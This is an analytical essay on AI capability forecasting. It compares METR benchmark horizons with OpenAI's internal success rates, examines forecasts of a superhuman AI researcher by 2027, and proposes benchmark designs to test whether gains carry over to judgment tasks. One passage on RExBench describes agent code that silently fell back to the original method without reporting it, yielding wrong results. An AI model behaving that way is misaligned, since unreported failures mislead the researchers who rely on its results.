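Naam also gives much smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, for which he matched the models on both sides of the comparison. These better measure how far benchmarks overstate performance at work. The larger ratios compare the best model anywhere with whatever the two companies' staff were using, so they may partly reflect differences between models. The ratios for the path in the original AI 2027 scenario are 111 and 114, but benchmark horizons have fallen behind that path, so these figures combine a forecasting error with the gap between benchmarks and work.

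#### A check with OpenAI's percentages

An internal horizon of 12 minutes looks surprisingly short next to a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. It is plausible, though, because 80% is a demanding standard. Suppose success falls with task length along the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, and place each of OpenAI's groups at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. The curves through OpenAI's percentages then give these horizons:

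| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. They hardly changed between March and October because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. But both 80% figures are far below the length of the shortest task in the data, so a small error in any of the four percentages would change them a lot. The 50% figure for October is within the range of task lengths in the data, and the one for March is fairly near it.

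The apparent size of the gap also depends on the success rate used. METR reportedly found a 50% benchmark horizon of about 40 hours in its November update, which is 18 times the October figure for OpenAI's own work. If the 80% benchmark horizon is a fifth as long, or 8 hours, it is 29 times the 80% horizon for OpenAI's own work.

### Is the benchmark figure too high?

Naam inferred the 26.7-hour figure from the index, and it doesn't fit well with METR's measurements. At METR's usual ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, a 50% horizon of one working week implies an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. Naam's estimate is around three times that, although it is for a date almost three months earlier.

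*My picture of the present in AI* puts the 80% horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour, at a time when METR's tasks were already too easy to measure 50% horizons reliably, a point reached in 2026. Getting from there to 26.7 hours would take about four and a half doublings, or 16 months at the recent rate, so it could not have happened by September unless progress was far faster than METR found.

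The fault may lie in converting ECI scores into hours. Lewis points out that the spacing of scores on the ECI depends on modelling assumptions. The conversion assumes that one more point corresponds to the same number of doublings in horizon for the newest models as for older ones. If the newest models score higher than any model with a reliable horizon, there is no data to test this. Lewis also warns that the index and METR's horizons may share measurement errors, since developers build models with benchmarks in mind. If so, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

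Using 8 hours instead of 26.7 lowers the ratios from 133 and 177 to 40 and 53, fairly close to Naam's matched ratios of 33 and 41. The most dramatic figures in his post are therefore probably several times too high, but a gap of 30-fold or more remains after the correction.

### Is the figure for real work too low?

Some tasks that people give an agent are impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist or changing a system the agent has no permission to touch. METR can remove such tasks from its benchmark, but real work includes them. If more than a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be zero. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the curve above would give an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes on the remaining tasks rather than 16, which would halve the gap. Nobody knows the true share. Naam lists impossible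 tasks among the objections he received.

METR and OpenAI may also define human time differently. METR timed newcomers, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If it means a colleague who knows the code, an hour on OpenAI's scale could be 5 to 18 hours on METR's, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

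METR's August study suggests that this correction is too large, at least for open-source work. The tasks in that study took maintainers 1.3 hours, so they would have taken newcomers 6.5 hours if newcomers are five times slower. METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicts about 17% success on tasks of that length, but the agent passed the tests in 38% of runs. The study had only 18 tasks, so this isn't conclusive. Still, familiarity with the code probably explains only some of the gap.

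Another objection is that researchers trust agents with harder tasks as models improve, which can hide progress even when the tasks' estimated length stays the same. Suppose that in March 80% of the two-to-four-hour tasks had clear instructions and 20% were vague, and that agents succeeded on 26% of the clear tasks and 11% of the vague ones. The average is 23%, as OpenAI found. Suppose that by October agents succeed on 61% of clear tasks and 36% of vague ones, but researchers now give them 40% clear tasks and 60% vague ones. The average is 46%, which also matches OpenAI's finding, but it would have been 56% with March's mix of tasks.

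OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign. Changing habits can also raise the success rate without any improvement in the model, as people learn which tasks agents are good at and how to explain them. Researchers also used far more computing. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI lists several possible causes of the recent rise, including a move to more expensive models. If some of the extra successes came from spending more on each task, they are weaker evidence of progress towards a superhuman coder, which has to be cheap.

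All these objections concern the work that staff delegate to agents. Engineers also do work that nobody delegates because an agent would obviously fail at it, and no correction to the delegated tasks accounts for that. The internal horizons could therefore be too long as estimates for the whole job.

### A constant gap and a growing one

A forecast can correct for a large gap between benchmarks and work if the gap stays the same size. A factor of 33 is almost exactly five doublings, which multiply by 32. If horizons at work double every 3.6 months, as on the benchmark, they reach any given length about 18 months after benchmark horizons do, so the forecaster can add 18 months to the date. Even Naam's ratio of 133 would add only about 25 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, a 33-fold gap would add almost three years.

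If horizons on real work double more slowly than benchmark horizons, adding a fixed delay to the benchmark forecast will not correct it. Suppose a milestone requires an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and the benchmark horizon was 8 hours in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, the benchmark horizon reaches 2,000 hours in spring 2029. In the table, the horizon on real work starts 33 times lower, at about 15 minutes, and grows at three different rates. The two slower rates are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

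| Doubling time at work | Gap in spring 2029 | Horizon at work reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | autumn 2030 |
| 5 months | about 155-fold | spring 2032 |
| 19 months | about 2,900-fold | 2047 |

The dates differ by up to 17 years, even though every row starts from the same gap. A forecaster gains more from knowing the growth rate on real work than from knowing whether today's gap is 20-fold or 50-fold. An error by the same factor in all of OpenAI's estimates of human time would change the gap but not the growth rate.

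Naam argues that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's percentages for March and October also show the gap growing, but the amount depends on the success rate used. At 50% success, the internal horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while a benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown 3.9-fold, so the gap widened by about half. At 80% success, the gap would have tripled, but that figure relies on a part of the curve where there is no data.

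The shift towards harder tasks could explain all of the widening at 50%. In the example above, keeping March's mix of tasks raised October's success rate from 46% to 56%. If success on the longer tasks had improved to the same degree, the internal horizon would have doubled about every three months, slightly faster than METR's trend. The example is invented, but a moderate change in what researchers delegate is enough to turn a growing gap into a shrinking one.

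Evidence from outside the companies is also inconclusive. METR's weaker finding from March, that acceptance by maintainers may improve more slowly than test scores, supports Naam. But in August 2025, METR had seen its agent make decent though incomplete progress on documentation, tests and code quality. It thought these skills might be improving about as fast as the agent's core logic, though from a lower level. METR added that much depends on whether AI judges can provide useful training rewards for work that no program can score.

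Seven months is too short to distinguish a real difference in growth from a change in habits, so a longer period would help. METR's recent trend implies that time horizons grow a hundredfold in two years. If horizons at work doubled every five months, they would grow about 28-fold in that time, and a change in the mix of tasks would have to be much larger than over seven months to explain the difference.

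## The attempt to extrapolate research taste

OpenAI's success rates cover work that researchers hand to agents, and very little of that work is deciding what to study next. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to forecast this skill directly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extended a trend in research taste and concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

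This milestone requires more than superhuman coding. A superhuman AI researcher must also choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next, matching the best human researcher at each. A company that had one would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI.

### A scale for taste

No standard benchmark measures research taste, so the forecasters rank an AI against human researchers. They assume that taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and they set the median researcher's taste at 1. The top researcher, at the 99.9th percentile, is 3.1 standard deviations above the median and has a taste of about 4, which means making four times as much progress as the median researcher from the same experiments. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.56.

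An AI moves up this scale as its "effective compute" grows. Effective compute is the computing power a company would need to train an equally good model with today's methods. Every tenfold increase adds a fixed number of standard deviations of taste. The AI Futures Project also assumes that every tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so in its model each ECI point corresponds to the same increase in taste.

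In the model, a company uses AI in place of every researcher whose taste is worse, and the company's taste is the average of the result. An AI at the human median would raise that average by only about 12%, because it replaces just the weaker half. One standard deviation higher, it would raise the average by about 48%, and an AI equal to the top researcher would multiply it by 3.6. So automated taste contributes little until AI passes most researchers, and then a great deal. (A plain average probably undercounts the best people, who often set the direction for everyone else.)

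To predict a date, the forecasters need to know where AI is on the scale now and how fast it is climbing, but they have little data on either. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, warns that only some of the model's parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. A survey with 12 responses is the main check on the shape of the human scale.

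In the summer, the forecasters drew on a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research to estimate how quickly AI research taste improves. The evaluation led Lifland to raise his estimate of the improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations for a given amount of AI progress. Halstead chose 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3. P-Zero's preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste, but only on verifiable tasks.

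### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main change between the summer and November was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the recent speed-up comes from AI, but it doesn't measure research taste.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

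Most of the published evidence is one graph of public and unreleased models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this.

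Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, so readers can't check the 80% figure. Even the redacted evidence may not be decisive, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

### From a doubled rate to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues work out from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation gives the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives a total of 1.72. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, this calculation gives 1.24 to 2.6.

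A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, and methods normally supply half of all progress, then doubling overall progress means tripling progress in methods. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling progress in methods with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.

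Cotra's range for this step is about four to nine times the labour. She then raises her estimate to around ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new idea takes more work. For a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 2, the same steps give roughly four to six times the labour, before that last adjustment.

This helps explain why the earlier model gave such a speed-up a low probability. In the summer Kokotajlo thought AI was making software engineers about twice as fast. Cotra's steps, applied in reverse, imply that doubling all the labour would make overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, and doubling the speed of coding would do less because coding is only part of the labour. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had similarly expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even Kokotajlo's version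 of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

In the summer, the forecasters had judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of their old scenario, AI 2027. But a speed-up of 1.7 in November is five months ahead of that scenario.

### The straight line to 2027

The simplest of the new methods assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace, without accelerating further, and that research taste will improve along with it. It predicts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

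In an example with an invented starting point, the best AI is half a standard deviation below the median researcher in September 2026 and must climb 3.6 standard deviations to reach the top researcher. If it gets there in September 2027 while AECI rises by 29 points, each standard deviation corresponds to about 8 points. At the older pace of 15 points a year, the same climb would take 23 months and end in August 2028. Most of the change in the forecast comes from the pace. Lowering the starting point by a whole standard deviation would add only about three months at the faster pace.

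Lifland and colleagues compare this line with several other methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
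| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The method based on staff estimates assumes exponential growth. The forecasters think this assumption may be too cautious, although the estimates themselves may be too generous. The automation method extends a graph that Anthropic published. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the same graph suggested that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own software research without more computing power.

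The last method uses the full AI Futures Model, which includes the further acceleration that better AI would bring. The forecasters ran it with its old parameter ranges and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median surviving run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September. This is better taste than in the simple extrapolation, which, together with the further acceleration, explains the earlier date. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the surviving runs.

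Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are not independent. Several rely on METR's estimate, and most of the rest use Anthropic's data about itself. If something unusual happened at Anthropic in 2026, or if its staff misjudge how much AI helps them, several of the dates would be wrong at once.

### What this implies for coding

The update contains little about superhuman coding itself. But in the AI Futures Model, the automated coder comes before the superhuman AI researcher, because a company can't do without its human researchers while it still needs people to write their code. If the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the automated coder should arrive by then. That is at least several months earlier than Kokotajlo's median in the summer, and at least about two years earlier than Lifland's.

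AI 2027's superhuman coder doesn't have to come first, because its definition is stricter than the automated coder's. A company might prefer AI researchers to human ones while the AI still had trouble with a few kinds of code.

In the summer, Halstead had already reasoned that if human-level taste was nearer than the group had guessed, human-level coding probably was too. The usual inference goes the other way, from coding benchmarks to judgment. His reasoning is sensible if the two skills tend to improve together, but the November tests of judgment left that uncertain.

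The forecasters' summer method for coding gives very different dates depending on whose estimate of the speed-up is used. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them 12 times as fast in October. If that figure were accurate for coding, an automated coder would arrive in February 2027 under Kokotajlo's other figures, which have the speed-up doubling every five months and an automated coder arriving when it reaches 20 times.

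*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates a much lower speed-up, about 1.3, from a survey of what share of staff or computing power OpenAI researchers would give up to keep the newest AI. With 1.3 as the starting value, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2029. The 1.3 estimate is somewhat low for this purpose, because the researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI.

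The figure of 12 is hard to believe. Tadepalli uses a model in which adding researchers brings diminishing returns, with output growing as the square root of their number. Matching even a sevenfold speed-up by hiring would then take 49 times as many researchers, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. He doubts that its researchers would agree. He also says he wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, a fivefold speed-up, but only on one burst of work that suited AI well. Staff who remember such bursts when a poll asks about their work in general will report numbers that are too high.

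### How many lines fit the graph

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how one draws the trend. METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. In the example above, a ratio of 1.1 would move the predicted arrival of the superhuman AI researcher to mid-2028, and 2.9 would move it to May 2027.

Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4, which would put the date in January 2028. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the acceleration is smaller than it looks. Alternatively, METR suggests, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own trend the better guide.

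Much of the rise may instead have been a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the models before it, and Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a step at Mythos and no other change in pace. METR's data on unreleased models count against that reading, but a mixture still fits. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, and needed a slope only 1.63 times the old one. The figure rose to 1.69 when the user allowed ten weeks for Anthropic to start benefiting from the model.

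These slopes would delay the date in the example by only about two months, so the jump has little effect on the forecast. The small number of data points is a bigger problem. When dprkay fitted the Opus models without Mythos, the line rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line above it. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the lines would soon cross. One explanation is that Anthropic was training its smaller models on Mythos's outputs and they were catching up.

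dprkay's own guess was that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old rate. On that reading a straight line would predict too late a date, because the pace is still rising. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests an earlier start, as it found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. dprkay also allowed that the whole pattern might be noise that happened to match what people already expected.

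Epoch AI had a similar problem with the speed-up it found in reasoning models, which included both a one-off jump and a steeper slope. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

### AI or computing power

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, points out that METR did not rule out the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

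Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes this further. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour supplies only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the whole acceleration falls below 50%. If that share were exactly 50%, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of 1.45 instead of 1.7.

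The straight-line forecast uses only the pace, so the cause matters only for whether that pace will last. Anthropic can keep increasing its experiment compute only while it can pay for chips and get them, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve. The filtered model's forecast depends more on the cause because it starts from the 1.7.

Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

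Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks in the autumn, although its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. This would be surprising if AI's help were already the main factor in who leads. The argument is suggestive at best, because a company can close the gap in public models while its rivals hold back stronger ones.

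### A wrong model or a wrong measurement

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also looked for reasons why the data had been so unexpected under their model, considering different parameters and changes to the model's structure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

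Their other results suggest two possible explanations. In the filtered model's surviving runs, AI had better taste than the simpler extrapolation assumes, so the forecasters may have underestimated how good AI's taste already was. They also infer that recent ECI points have each added more to AI's usefulness in research than earlier points did, so a model that assumed a steadier relationship would have adjusted too slowly.

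The measurement could also be too high. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats METR's estimate as a fact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3. A forecaster who gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance, and who thinks a report like METR's is ten times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't, should now give it a chance of about 30%. This calculation is too sceptical if the old model deserved little trust, and its authors never trusted it completely. But it shows how much of the new forecast comes from setting the old one aside.

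Mowshowitz, who had expected a result like METR's, changed his forecast less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if there were still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are treating 2027 as the baseline because of a few points on a graph.

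### Inferred taste and observed taste

Even if METR's doubled rate is exactly right, it applies to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) expresses the same reservation about extending METR's findings to more complex work. The extrapolation converts points on a benchmark index into standard deviations of taste, so it assumes that taste improves in step with verifiable skills. If taste improved half as much per AECI point, the example's date would move from September 2027 to September 2028. If it improved a third as much, the date would be September 2029.

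The forecasters reply that AI seems to be speeding up real research, not only passing tests. A research speed-up is better evidence about judgment than a coding score, because an AI that chose bad experiments would waste computing power and slow progress. But AI could also speed up research by writing code faster, running more experiments or making each experiment cheaper, while people still choose the direction.

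In the AI Futures Model, AI can help research only through coding and taste. If faster coding alone can't produce a 1.7x speed-up in a run, better taste has to supply the rest, or the run is discarded. The taste of a median researcher in the remaining runs therefore depends partly on what the forecasters assumed about coding. If faster coding helps more than they assumed, AI could have worse taste and still produce the same acceleration.

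Anthropic has also tested taste more directly. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, it took real research sessions and compared an AI's proposed next step with the human researcher's. Claude Opus 4.7's step was better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. The result depends on the judge, since an AI judge may favour suggestions like its own.

A score of 60% is also hard to place on the forecasters' scale without knowing how often a top researcher's next step beats a median researcher's. An AI that beats the median researcher 60% of the time is about two standard deviations above the median, most of the way to the top, if that figure is 65%, but only about half a standard deviation above if it is 95%. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to spend the next six months on.

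## How one could test whether benchmark gains carry over

The forecast for research taste assumes that taste improves in step with skills a program can score. More data points on METR's chart can't confirm this. A sceptic and an AI 2027 author agreed that their disagreement depended on whether METR's trend would continue. It did, yet people still disagree about what AI can do at real work. A useful test needs a result that the two sides predict differently. One side thinks gains on verifiable tasks carry over to judgment tasks, perhaps after a fixed delay, while the other thinks judgment improves more slowly, so the delay keeps growing.

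### Pairs of tasks that differ in feedback

METR (2025) suggested that AI may be better at tasks that a program can score. One way to test this is to compare time horizons on different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared them on nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. But benchmarks from different fields differ in many ways at once, so a short horizon in one field may have nothing to do with whether a program can score the work.

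*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for the cause within METR's own tasks. GPT-5.4 labeled each task for about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its score. The author then compared these features with the gaps between four models' actual success rates and those predicted by their time-horizon curves. Of the features chosen in advance, only whether known approaches were enough to solve the task had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant. Every task was software work that a program could grade, so the data contained no judgment tasks for comparison.

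An experiment could vary the feedback an agent gets. Suppose the task is to make a data-processing program faster without changing its output. In one version, the agent gets tests and a timing script that it can run as often as it likes. In the other, it gets the same program and request but no tests or timings, and it can't run the code. The researchers score both versions with the same private tests, so only the feedback differs.

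People also work more slowly without tests, so researchers would have to time engineers on the task with and without tests, using different engineers for each version. If the task takes four hours with tests and six without, researchers should compare a model's results on the version without tests to its results on a six-hour task with tests.

Suppose a model's horizon is 8 hours with feedback and 2 hours without. The horizon without feedback is two doublings behind, or about seven months at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling. A year later, the horizon with feedback would be about 80 hours. If gains carry over, the horizon without feedback would be about 20 hours, still a quarter as long. If the horizon without feedback doubled only half as often, it would be about 6 hours, and the ratio would have grown from 4 to almost 13. Researchers should repeat the test over several model generations,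 because one developer might have trained a model on similar tasks.

The weakness of this design is that both versions have a correct answer, which the researchers merely hide from the agent. Real judgment tasks don't have one. A complementary design is to grade the same piece of work twice, once for whether it works and once for its quality. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI, does roughly this. Its "basic" score leaves out taste and design preferences, while its "tasteful" score includes them. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives both for four models:

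| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

The model with the best basic score had the worst tasteful score, so the two don't always rise together. But three weeks later, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, with 33 tasteful solutions each. OpenAI's models went from far behind to level in one generation, if the two sets of results are comparable. They may not be, because the listed score for Opus 4.8 also rose, from 25.0% to 30.5%.

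The three leading models solved quite different tasks. Of the 55 tasks for which at least one model produced a tasteful solution, all three did so for only 13. A test with a handful of tasks could therefore rank them in almost any order.

"Hard to verify" also covers several kinds of difficulty. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares the usual split between easy- and hard-to-verify tasks to a split between ravens and all other birds. One commenter expects AI to automate tasks that merely take a lot of resources to verify long before it automates the other kinds. A study should report separately on work that takes a lot of resources to check, work whose results take years to appear, and work on which experts disagree, because an average could hide rapid progress on one kind and none on another.

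### Questions whose answers arrive later

A research idea is hard to judge today, but there will be some evidence of its quality in a year. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, used this delay to get answers that a model couldn't have memorised. They gave models a fixed collection of evidence, mostly from before January 2025, with no internet access, and asked about later events, for which they collected the correct answers in November 2025. One task was to pick which of four papers from the same conference would be cited most. Another was to predict which of four levels of recognition a paper would get, from acceptance in a secondary collection to a best-paper award.

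Asking models to predict research outcomes tests whether they can recognise promising research, separately from whether they can carry it out. If benchmark gains carry over, each generation of models should predict better on fresh questions and eventually outperform experts. Otherwise, accuracy should stay close to that of a simple formula based on cues such as a topic's popularity. A test of carry-over would therefore need to compare models with both experts and such a formula.

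The first results are hard to interpret as a measure of judgment. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy roughly doubled, from 27% to 56%, when the number of messages it could exchange with its tools was raised from 15 to 50. But tools helped most on questions about professors' research, where an agent could look through their earlier publications. They added about 60 percentage points on those questions, but only about 10 on questions about citations and little on those about awards.

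Random guessing among the four levels on the award questions would score 25%, but on the 122 papers from after the cutoff, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.5%. Scores so far below chance suggest a problem other than poor judgment, such as running out of messages before answering, which happened in 29% of the runs that Ye and colleagues analysed. Correct answers are also doubtful, because an AI judge noted luck or guessing in 43% of the successful runs.

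Ye and colleagues also asked award questions about papers from before the cutoff, to see whether models were remembering the winners. A model that remembered them should do better on the older papers. Only three of the 11 models did, while seven did better on the newer ones. The two sets probably differ in some other way, so it is hard to tell how much memory contributed.

The method's main weakness is that citations and awards are imperfect signs of quality. A mediocre paper on a fashionable topic may get more citations than an excellent one on a neglected topic. The method also requires waiting for outcomes that came after a model's training data ends. GPT-5.2's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so only about two months of new outcomes were available by November, compared with ten for the other models. Testing a model's judgment about the next two years takes two years, and by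 then newer models will have replaced it.

Someone could use the same method for software architecture. Models and senior engineers would predict which parts of current open-source projects the maintainers will have rewritten by 2029. Each project's history would then show which predictions were right. This is much closer to choosing an architecture that must last five years, though it still wouldn't show how the rejected designs would have fared.

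### Extending published research

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can carry out experiments whose solutions nobody has published. Its 12 tasks are follow-ups to published AI papers. For each task, an expert wrote the code, recorded the results and kept both off the public web. The agent gets the original paper, its code and instructions for the follow-up. For example, one paper tested whether language models could learn an invented word from its definition. The follow-up uses real English words with new meanings, to see whether the old meaning interferes with learning the new one. A program then runs the agent's code and checks whether the results match the expert's closely enough.

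RExBench tests how well agents can implement new research when a person has already chosen the question, so it doesn't measure their taste in choosing questions. The best of the original agents, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, succeeded 33% of the time. A later agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42%.

The researchers also gave agents hints, such as which file to edit. These raised the success rate by about 10 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, to 43%, and by about 20 points for the newer Opus 4.5, to 62%. If models were learning to work without guidance, I would expect hints to help less with each generation, so a growing benefit would support the sceptics' view. But Edwards and colleagues suggest that a model needs some basic competence before it can use a hint, which could also explain the difference. Results from later generations should show which explanation is right, because the benefit should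 shrink once models can find the right file themselves.

The agents in RExBench couldn't run Python while they worked, so they never saw whether their code did what they intended. Running the benchmark again with Python allowed would provide matched pairs with little extra work.

Better models also failed in ways that were harder to notice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 6 runs that finished without an error but gave the wrong result, and Claude 4 Sonnet had 24, partly because more of its code ran. In one task, the new code raised an error and the program fell back on the original paper's method without reporting it. RExBench catches this because the expert's answer is known. In real research there is no such answer to compare with, and somebody might publish the wrong result.

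Edwards and colleagues say the instructions in RExBench are clearer than the ones researchers usually get. A supervisor may only say "How about we try X this time?", and much of the difficulty is turning that into an experiment. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of research taste, but if a model that excels at other coding benchmarks scored low, that would be a strong sign that its gains don't carry over.

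### Changing one part of the recipe

Most reasoning benchmarks have used tasks that involve only text, are easy to grade, and take human experts a few hours, with the experts doing better than AI. Epoch AI considers this recipe obsolete and proposes giving up at least one of its features. Giving up just one makes it easier to interpret a model's failures:

| Feature given up | Example | What failure would suggest |
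|---|---|---|
| Text only | Match labelled pieces of IKEA furniture to steps in the manual (the best models scored about 40%) | Weak visual or spatial reasoning |
| Short tasks | Rebuild a whole program | Trouble keeping a long project coherent |
| Easy grading | Publish a law review article or win a best-paper award | Weak judgment or writing |
| Human superiority | Improve an AI model's training as much as possible | A limit that may lie beyond human skill |

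The direct way to test whether benchmark gains carry over is to try AI on work that is hard to grade. For example, law review editors could judge AI-written articles by their usual standard without knowing which ones AI wrote, though a journal accepts too few articles for a precise measurement.

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has long tasks that are still easy to grade. Mantell and Stewart announced it in June 2026. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can read the documentation, run the original program and try its own version on some of the tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests on average and counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's on all of them.

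In one example from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. It failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks, but nobody has timed one. At launch, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex tasks.

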